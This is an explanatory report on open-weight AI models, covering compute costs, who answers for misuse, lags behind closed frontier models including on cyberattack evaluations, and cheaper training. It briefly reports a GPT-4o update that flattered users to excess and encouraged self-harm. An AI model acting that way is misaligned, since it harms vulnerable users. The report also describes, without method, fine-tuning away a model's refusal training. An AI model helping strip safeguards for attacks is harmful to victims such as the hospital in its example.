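# Open-Weight AI Built with Modest Computing Power, and Who Answers for Its Misuse

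## Open-weight models, computing power and the people involved

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, so users can have their own copy of the model. Most people instead use AI through services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, where they send text to computers the company runs and receive text back, but never the model itself. OpenAI has also published weights for some models, as have Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and several universities.

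Many of these publishers work with far less computing power than the leading laboratories. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Two Chinese companies that publish weights, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. Their models are still useful to both honest and dishonest people. Once copies circulate, the publisher cannot see how people use them, which makes it hard to settle who should answer when someone uses one to do harm.

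### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts a text's tokens into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, runs trillions of tokens through the model in batches, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely. The trained weights can be stored in a file, which for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. To run the model, a person also needs its architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and some code, and publishers of weights normally supply both.

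Anyone who has these files can run the model offline and keep patient records or trade secrets on site. They can also study its internal workings, which some safety research requires. They can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on examples they choose, to teach it a language the developer neglected or to stop it from declining certain requests, and then publish the altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts most of these abilities among the benefits of open release and several among its dangers.

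An online service allows some of this too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers, and researchers have broken safeguards that way. But the company still sees the traffic and can filter requests and answers, close an account, and change or withdraw the model. It can also release the model's weights later, a step it could not reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases of 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, an online model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI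 could have published a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines.

### Open-weight and open-source

People often call all open-weight models "open-source", but most don't qualify as such under the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*. It requires developers to release the weights with the code that produced them and information about the training data. The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model, and many open-weight licences don't fully allow this. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Apertus* that most of today's open models fall short of the definition because their developers publish the weights but disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens. Their own model, Apertus, meets the definition. It comes from a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing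 centre, and the group published the training code, the data preparation scripts, and copies of the model from several points in its training.

The extra material lets a company train a new model from scratch. A company that holds only weights can keep training them, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that it cannot rebuild the model with a different mixture of data or a different architecture, and may reach a "dead end" if the original developer stops publishing. An outsider with only the weights can test what a model does, but will often need the data to find out why it does so or where a dangerous skill came from.

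Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, go further and reject the split between open and closed altogether. They divide an AI system into eight components, including data, source code, weights and human labour, each of which a developer can open to a greater or lesser degree. They complain that policymakers tend to treat openness as a single feature. They are right for many purposes, but misuse is a partial exception. Someone who wants to strip a model's safeguards and run it privately needs very little besides the weights, which open-source and open-weight models both provide.

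### Three uses of computing power

Developing and running a model takes computing power, or compute, at several stages, and different people often pay for different stages. Developers first run experiments in which they train small versions, compare designs and generate practice data, and they throw most of the results away. They then do the final training run, which produces the weights that they publish or sell access to. After that, each answer the model gives a user takes more computation, called inference.

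The final training run accounts for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, with wide margins of error. Its share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does.

López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, obtained the internal logs of Kyutai, a French laboratory that built Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. The ratio of total compute to final-training compute depended heavily on how new the work was. It was about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly standard text component and about 40 for the novel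 speech model at its centre. A developer who follows a known design can therefore hope to use much less compute. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to reduce it.

Inference costs money every time a model is used. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on research and training. Whoever runs an open-weight model pays for its inference, so a small developer can release a model that millions of people use without buying chips to serve them.

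### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains where the six comes from. When a token passes through the model, in what is called the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards to calculate how the error depends on each weight and on each intermediate value. These two calculations each take about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four. Inference needs only the forward pass,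 so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

The European Commission (2025) works through a small case in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Denain and Wu assume that training runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, this run would cost between $90,000 and $420,000, not counting any experiments.

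The rule is rough but serviceable. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another, which took less than 10% of the compute in the models that the GPT-3 paper covers. For the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% more. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the weights. For these models, as *UberWeb* (2026) explains, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, takes about as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 30 billion.

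### The people in the chain

Between the first training run and the person at the keyboard there may be several parties, each with decisions of their own.

| Role | Who holds it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Whoever trained the model and first published its weights | The training data, the size of the model, the safeguards inside it, the tests before release, and whether to publish at all |
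| Modifier | Anyone who changes a published model and uses or republishes the result | Which skills or safeguards to add or remove, whether to test again, and whether to pass the result on |
| Host | A site that stores weights and distributes them | Which models to accept, which to take down, and what to ask of people who upload or download |
| Deployer | Whoever builds a model into a product or service and runs it | The purpose, the filters around the model, who may use it, and what records to keep |
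| User | Whoever gives the model its instructions | What to ask for and what to do with the answer |

Other sources divide the chain differently. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use "downstream developer" for people who modify a model, whether by retraining it or by extending it with tools. EU law uses the term "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

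One person or organization can hold several of these roles. A host that also lets visitors run models on its own machines can monitor how the models are used, much as a deployer can. A criminal who downloads a model, retrains it and runs it at home is its modifier, deployer and user.

Each role has its own means of preventing harm. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2024, gives the example of sexual images made of a real person without consent. The original developer can screen the training data, modifiers can build in filters, hosts can refuse models tailored to making such images, and deployers can detect the images and let victims report them. Because so many parties can act, each can easily assume that another has.

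Knowledge is scattered in the same way. Williams and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model may know too little about it to judge the risks, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models more often pass through many hands and several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

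### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

"Responsible" is a slippery word, and much of the argument over open-weight models turns on which sense of it people have in mind.

A person is accountable if others can require her to explain her decisions and can make her bear consequences for them, such as a fine or the loss of a contract, permit or job. Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo punishment for it, and its extent varies by jurisdiction. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, whether or not a court is involved. It depends on what a person knew or should have known, what she intended, and whether she had a fair chance to act otherwise.

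A person can be liable, blameworthy or accountable without being all three. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for the damage a delivery driver does on his round, even if the employer chose and trained him with care and so is not to blame. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown when he could easily have thrown a rope deserves blame, but in many English-speaking jurisdictions he does not have to compensate the family. A pilot who lands a damaged aircraft in a field must account for her decisions to investigators, who may well find that she did everything right.

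Being part of the cause does not by itself establish any of the three. A chip maker, for example, is part of the cause of everything people do with its chips, but hardly anyone thinks it should answer for all of it.

### An example with four parties

Suppose a large laboratory trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, trains it to refuse requests for help with crime, and then publishes the weights. The laboratory's staff know that other people can undo this refusal training.

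A company of six people downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of computer code and security reports, because its customers want help finding weak points in their own networks. By the rule above, the laboratory's run took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7,500 times the company's 8.4 × 10²⁰. The company rents the chips for a few thousand dollars. It checks that the new model is better at finding weak points and still refuses the most obvious criminal requests, then publishes the weights on a hosting site.

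A stranger using a false name downloads the company's version, spends a weekend removing the safeguards, and uploads the result. He doesn't intend to commit a crime and asks for no money. Some months later a criminal downloads the stranger's copy, runs it on his own machines, and uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The hospital cancels operations for a week and spends $20 million on recovery, which is more than the six-person company is ever likely to earn. The police don't find the criminal or the stranger.

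The criminal intended the harm. The stranger removed the obstacle, the company added the skill the attack relied on, and the laboratory did nearly all the training that made the model capable. The hospital had never dealt with any of them. Who should answer for the harm it suffered?

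## How far open models trail the frontier, and what it takes to run them

How much the criminal in that example could do depends a good deal on how capable a model he could download. The most capable models have nearly always been closed, and the best open-weight ones have trailed them. Researchers measure this lag by how long ago the best closed model reached the capability that the best open-weight model has now. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and ten months. The estimates vary partly because researchers used different methods and partly because they tested different skills.

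### How Epoch AI measures a lag

Measuring a lag requires a common scale for models of different dates, and a rule for deciding when one has caught up with another. The usual raw material is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In May 2026, Epoch AI used it to repeat the following calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May:

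1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score among those available by that day.
2. Look back through the closed models that have held the record, and find the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The average of those daily counts was four months.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the second step. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out on 18 November 2025. If catching up means scoring higher, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier.

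Epoch's rule is looser, because the scores are only estimates. Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates every score each time, and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. A model that is slightly behind on the best estimate can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

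In October 2025 Epoch AI had reported a lag of about three months, and a gap of 7 points, for the period since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the unrounded October figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and Epoch had averaged over capability levels rather than days. The lag also varied a lot within that period. An open model from DeepSeek took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

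The measured gap also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared. Release-day figures therefore show the gap at its smallest. They were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch rated level with the frontier.

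### Why a past lag is not a forecast

All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open models match. People planning ahead want to know when an open model will match today's closed ones, but nobody can measure that until it happens. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached its level 130 days later. In September 2024, an observer could only guess at the length of that gap from earlier ones.

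Extending a trend line is a risky way to predict the gap between open and frontier models. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post from an AI company, drew a line through past gaps on one benchmark, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. On that date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The post warned against relying on a single benchmark, but using more would not remove the main difficulty, which is that such a forecast assumes open developers will copy the next advance about as fast as the last one. The next advance may be of a different kind.

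### The lag on cyberattacks

A general index mixes dangerous skills with harmless ones. Cyberattack is the dangerous skill with the most published measurements, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest called for ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

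AISI also ran a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the longer exercises less weight because it has few of them and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

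The institute would not say whether open models could repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, partly repeated it. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It did worse at turning known browser flaws into attacks. It could not run arbitrary code through any of the 41 flaws tested, while the strongest closed models did so with 20.

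By December the next Kimi model had gone further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while downloadable models have become more skilled.

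Z.ai made a bolder claim for its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that the model had beaten Mythos 5, then about two months old, on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's broader cyber index, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months before. A later Epoch study found that it could still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

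### Public and private benchmarks

Open models lag further behind closed models on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Lag here is the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model passing the same score.

The most likely explanation is that developers can prepare for a public test. Its questions may end up in the training data, or a developer may keep adjusting a model until its score rises, and neither helps much with questions the developer has never seen. Epoch suspects that open developers do more of this adjusting. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to appear close behind. It also calls their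 models genuinely strong and thinks it naive to attribute their standing to test preparation alone.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a larger gap on a private benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, and was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. The gap was smaller on a public benchmark of software repairs, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on a public set of mathematics problems, but every leading model scored above 97%, so that benchmark can no longer show a gap between them. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

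Faulty hosting may be a more innocent explanation for part of the difference between public and private results. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use a copy of the model hosted by someone other than its developer. If that copy runs with faults, the open model looks worse than it is, and this happens mostly on private tests. Some private benchmarks also favour closed models. OpenAI, for example, had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. But faulty hosting is a poor explanation for CAISI's result, because the centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks.

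For unfamiliar work, the longer lags are therefore probably closer to the truth, though a little too long. Other results fit this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which hardly any developer would have trained for. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier overall. AISI put the same model only five months behind on short cyber tasks, so any single figure for the lag depends on the tasks chosen.

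### What it takes to run an open model

People sometimes picture an open-weight model as something that runs on a laptop. Some do, but the ones that come closest to the frontier are enormous. The main constraint is memory, because a computer must hold all the weights close to its processor to run a model at a reasonable speed:

memory for weights in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and users can round them to 4 bits. This step, called quantisation, cuts the memory needed to a quarter but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Amazon Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion.

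| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| The laboratory's model in the hospital example | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce these figures. Ergo uses only 55 billion parameters for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep the whole model loaded.

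Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI calculated that it can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, though long answers lower that limit. Besides the weights, the card needs memory for other software (about 2 GB) and for the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 6.6 GB, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs around 25 GB in total and fits comfortably. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 GB and the same model no longer fits without further compression.

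Kimi K3 would need 44 of these cards for its weights alone. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory, are more practical, and ten would just hold the weights. Buying ten is far beyond a hobbyist's budget, but people can rent them. At the rates that Denain and Wu assume, a dozen chips would cost $18 to $36 an hour, so a criminal with a modest budget could run even the largest open models for a few days. People who don't mind a hosting company seeing their traffic can pay by the token instead. AISI estimates that one long run at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 with the Claude models they resemble.

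Models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card are weaker than the best models, though by less than their size suggests. In August 2025 Epoch compared the best of these small models with the best models of any size, using trend lines through each group's scores. The small models trailed by 6 to 7 months on two sets of exam questions and a combined index, and by 12 months on a ranking that draws on users' votes between pairs of answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

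More recent scores suggest that this lag has not shrunk. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on the card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch AI index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and the margins of error overlap widely. So a model small enough for one gaming card roughly matched a ten-month-old frontier model, while the best open models of any size were four to six months behind the frontier.

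### What a lag of months means for a rule-maker

AISI treats the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new capability, their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Testing closed models also warns governments by giving them a fair idea of what anyone will be able to download within the year. Six months is long enough to fix a web browser, but too short for most hospitals to replace old equipment or for most legislatures to write and pass a law.

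The warning is incomplete because all these measurements leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so a skill may exist for some time before anyone outside can test for it. Because the estimates disagree, a cautious government should plan around the shorter ones. If it prepares for a skill to become public in three months and the skill takes eight, it loses little, but the opposite mistake leaves people exposed.

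A steady lag also doesn't limit how capable open models become. If the lag stays at six months permanently, a skill that first appears in a closed model in January can be downloaded in July, and every later skill, however dangerous, can be downloaded six months after it appears. Better closed models do little for the hospital in the earlier example unless someone uses them to fix its network.

This holds only as long as at least one laboratory near the frontier keeps publishing its weights. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one was 177 days behind. The lag would therefore roughly double, to six months, if every Chinese developer stopped publishing, but would not change if only the American developers stopped.

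Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, up from 159 for the best closed model in April. If the lag of four to six months holds, an open-weight model will match that score between March and May 2027. If the older figure for gaming cards also holds, a model with that score will run on a single card by November 2027.

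## Training a capable model with less computing power

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with few chips can make up part of the difference by finding better algorithms and data, copying other people's ideas, training on a stronger model's outputs, or borrowing chips from strangers over the internet. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that a method closes the gap only if it helps poor laboratories more than rich ones. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains.

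### Better algorithms and data

An algorithmic improvement gets more capability out of the same number of operations. It may be a new architecture, a better way of adjusting the weights, or a rearrangement of the arithmetic that leaves chips idle less often. Better data has a similar effect, since a model learns more from a clear textbook than from a page of advertisements. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, provides an example of one algorithmic improvement. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the project's mixture-of-experts recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as its older dense one, and 3.6 times as fast on the chips the team had.

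Marin has ten full-time staff. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on about 18 trillion tokens. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 puts the total compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). The team first trained four small versions, using about 1% of that compute, and found an instability that it could fix before the main run. At the rates that Denain and Wu assume, renting chips for the main run would cost roughly $3 million to $15 million. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute, as Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, was due to end on 1 December.

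Ten people can therefore train a large model if they follow known designs and somebody lends them the chips. Inventing the designs may not take many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the original experiments. About half of the innovations could have been developed on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments behind the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost less than $250 on rented chips today.

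These totals understate the compute used, because Barnett could count only what the inventors published. They leave out failed attempts and most of the later work that checked whether an idea still helped in a large model. The compute used to develop new innovations was also rising about 2.5-fold a year. Ho adds that rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Ho doubts that poorer laboratories will innovate faster, and I see little in Barnett's figures to contradict him. They show that a small group can have a valuable idea, but once the group publishes it, every laboratory can use it to reduce the compute it needs.

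### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Researchers usually express this kind of progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Their estimates run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. The time that a 100-fold fall takes is

years = log 100 ÷ log (yearly factor)

which gives 4.2 years at the low rate and 1.1 years at the high one. The laboratory in the hospital example used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $8 million to $35 million of rented computing. A hundredth of that is $80,000 to $350,000, which a company of six might raise. The rate decides whether such a company could train an equally capable model from scratch next year or only in the next decade.

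Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The 3-fold figure, which Barnett cites, covers only pretraining and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Much of the recent progress has come from those later stages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes post-training but excludes distilled models, because part of the compute behind a distilled model was used to train the model it learned from. It estimates about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

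Their range is so wide because of one number that they could estimate only roughly. They assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from more compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, they needed families of models that differ in size but share a recipe, and they had only three, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the factor was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20.

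The highest estimates come from a more direct method, which tracks how quickly the least compute anyone has used to reach each capability level falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell about 16-fold a year for the typical level and about 60-fold in a weighted average across levels. Ho and colleagues also tried this method, got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold with a median near 10-fold, and judged it unreliable.

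The estimated rate at which training compute requirements fall is biased upward. If someone underestimates the compute behind one small model, that model sets a false record, and a wasteful first model makes the later fall look steeper than it was. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the capability levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with what seems to have been far less compute, a difference too large to reflect one week of progress. Newer models also save training compute by using more compute at inference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it writes so many more tokens per answer that it can cost more to use.

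The direct method is still the right one for estimating when a small developer can train a model as capable as last year's, because it counts the gains from distillation and lengthy reasoning, both of which real developers use. I would guess that the compute needed to catch up falls 10- to 20-fold a year, so a 100-fold fall takes one and a half to two years, but the evidence for any single figure is poor.

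### The "Secret Sauce" study

Averages like these hide large differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what everyone had learned from what particular companies knew. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated training compute by the usual rule, and took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Then they fitted this equation:

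log-odds of the score = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect captures each developer's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model from 50% to about 69%. Using this figure, the researchers could convert each of the other effects into an equivalent amount of compute.

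Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to the low estimate.

Developers differed far more than that. Microsoft came out 61 times as efficient as the baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for thrift, was only 2.3 times as efficient. The developer effect includes the use of stronger models as teachers, so not all of it reflects secret techniques. Within companies, efficiency also varied 41-fold between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, perhaps because companies tune some models for this sort of test and others for different work.

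The savings were largest at modest levels of ability. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, these declines average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Including small developers therefore moves the study's estimate from near the bottom of the range of estimates to the top. The 8,000-fold figure is somewhat suspect, since a single tiny model trained for the test could produce it.

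At the frontier, performance came mostly from compute. The study compares Llama 2 70B, the best model of its first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of its last, and attributes 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's to scale. Its estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold looks too high if it describes these two models. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷, roughly seven times the highest figure that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies for Grok 4, a later model and one of the largest of its time. A lower figure would reduce the share that compute explains, but even a 500-fold rise would be far larger than the shared gain of 7.5-fold.

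The data also stop in March 2025, when models that reason at length were still new, and the equation does not account for inference. On a set of hard mathematics problems, where such reasoning helps most, Mertens and colleagues found a shared 11-fold gain and estimated compute's share at the frontier to be 73%. Compute mattered most on both tests, though by a somewhat smaller margin in mathematics.

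### Copying other people's ideas

A laboratory that knows an idea works can skip most of the trials that led to it. If copying turned a project as novel as Kyutai's speech model into one as standard as its text component, total compute would fall about sixfold, though this is a rough guess based on one laboratory's logs.

Ideas spread through papers, published weights, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

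The copier still has to find out what works and then train a model, which may take three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for research. The leaders also copy, and open-weight developers make that easy for them. Ho concludes that copying favours poorer laboratories only slightly. He may underestimate this advantage, since a leading laboratory has fewer unfamiliar results to learn from, but it seems unlikely to be tenfold.

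### Distillation

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer collects its answers to many questions and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. In the stricter technical sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an outsider usually cannot see. The teacher learned to reason through trial and error that its developer has already paid for, and the student only has to imitate the result.

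DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by using R1's answers to train several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the trained models' scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
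| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

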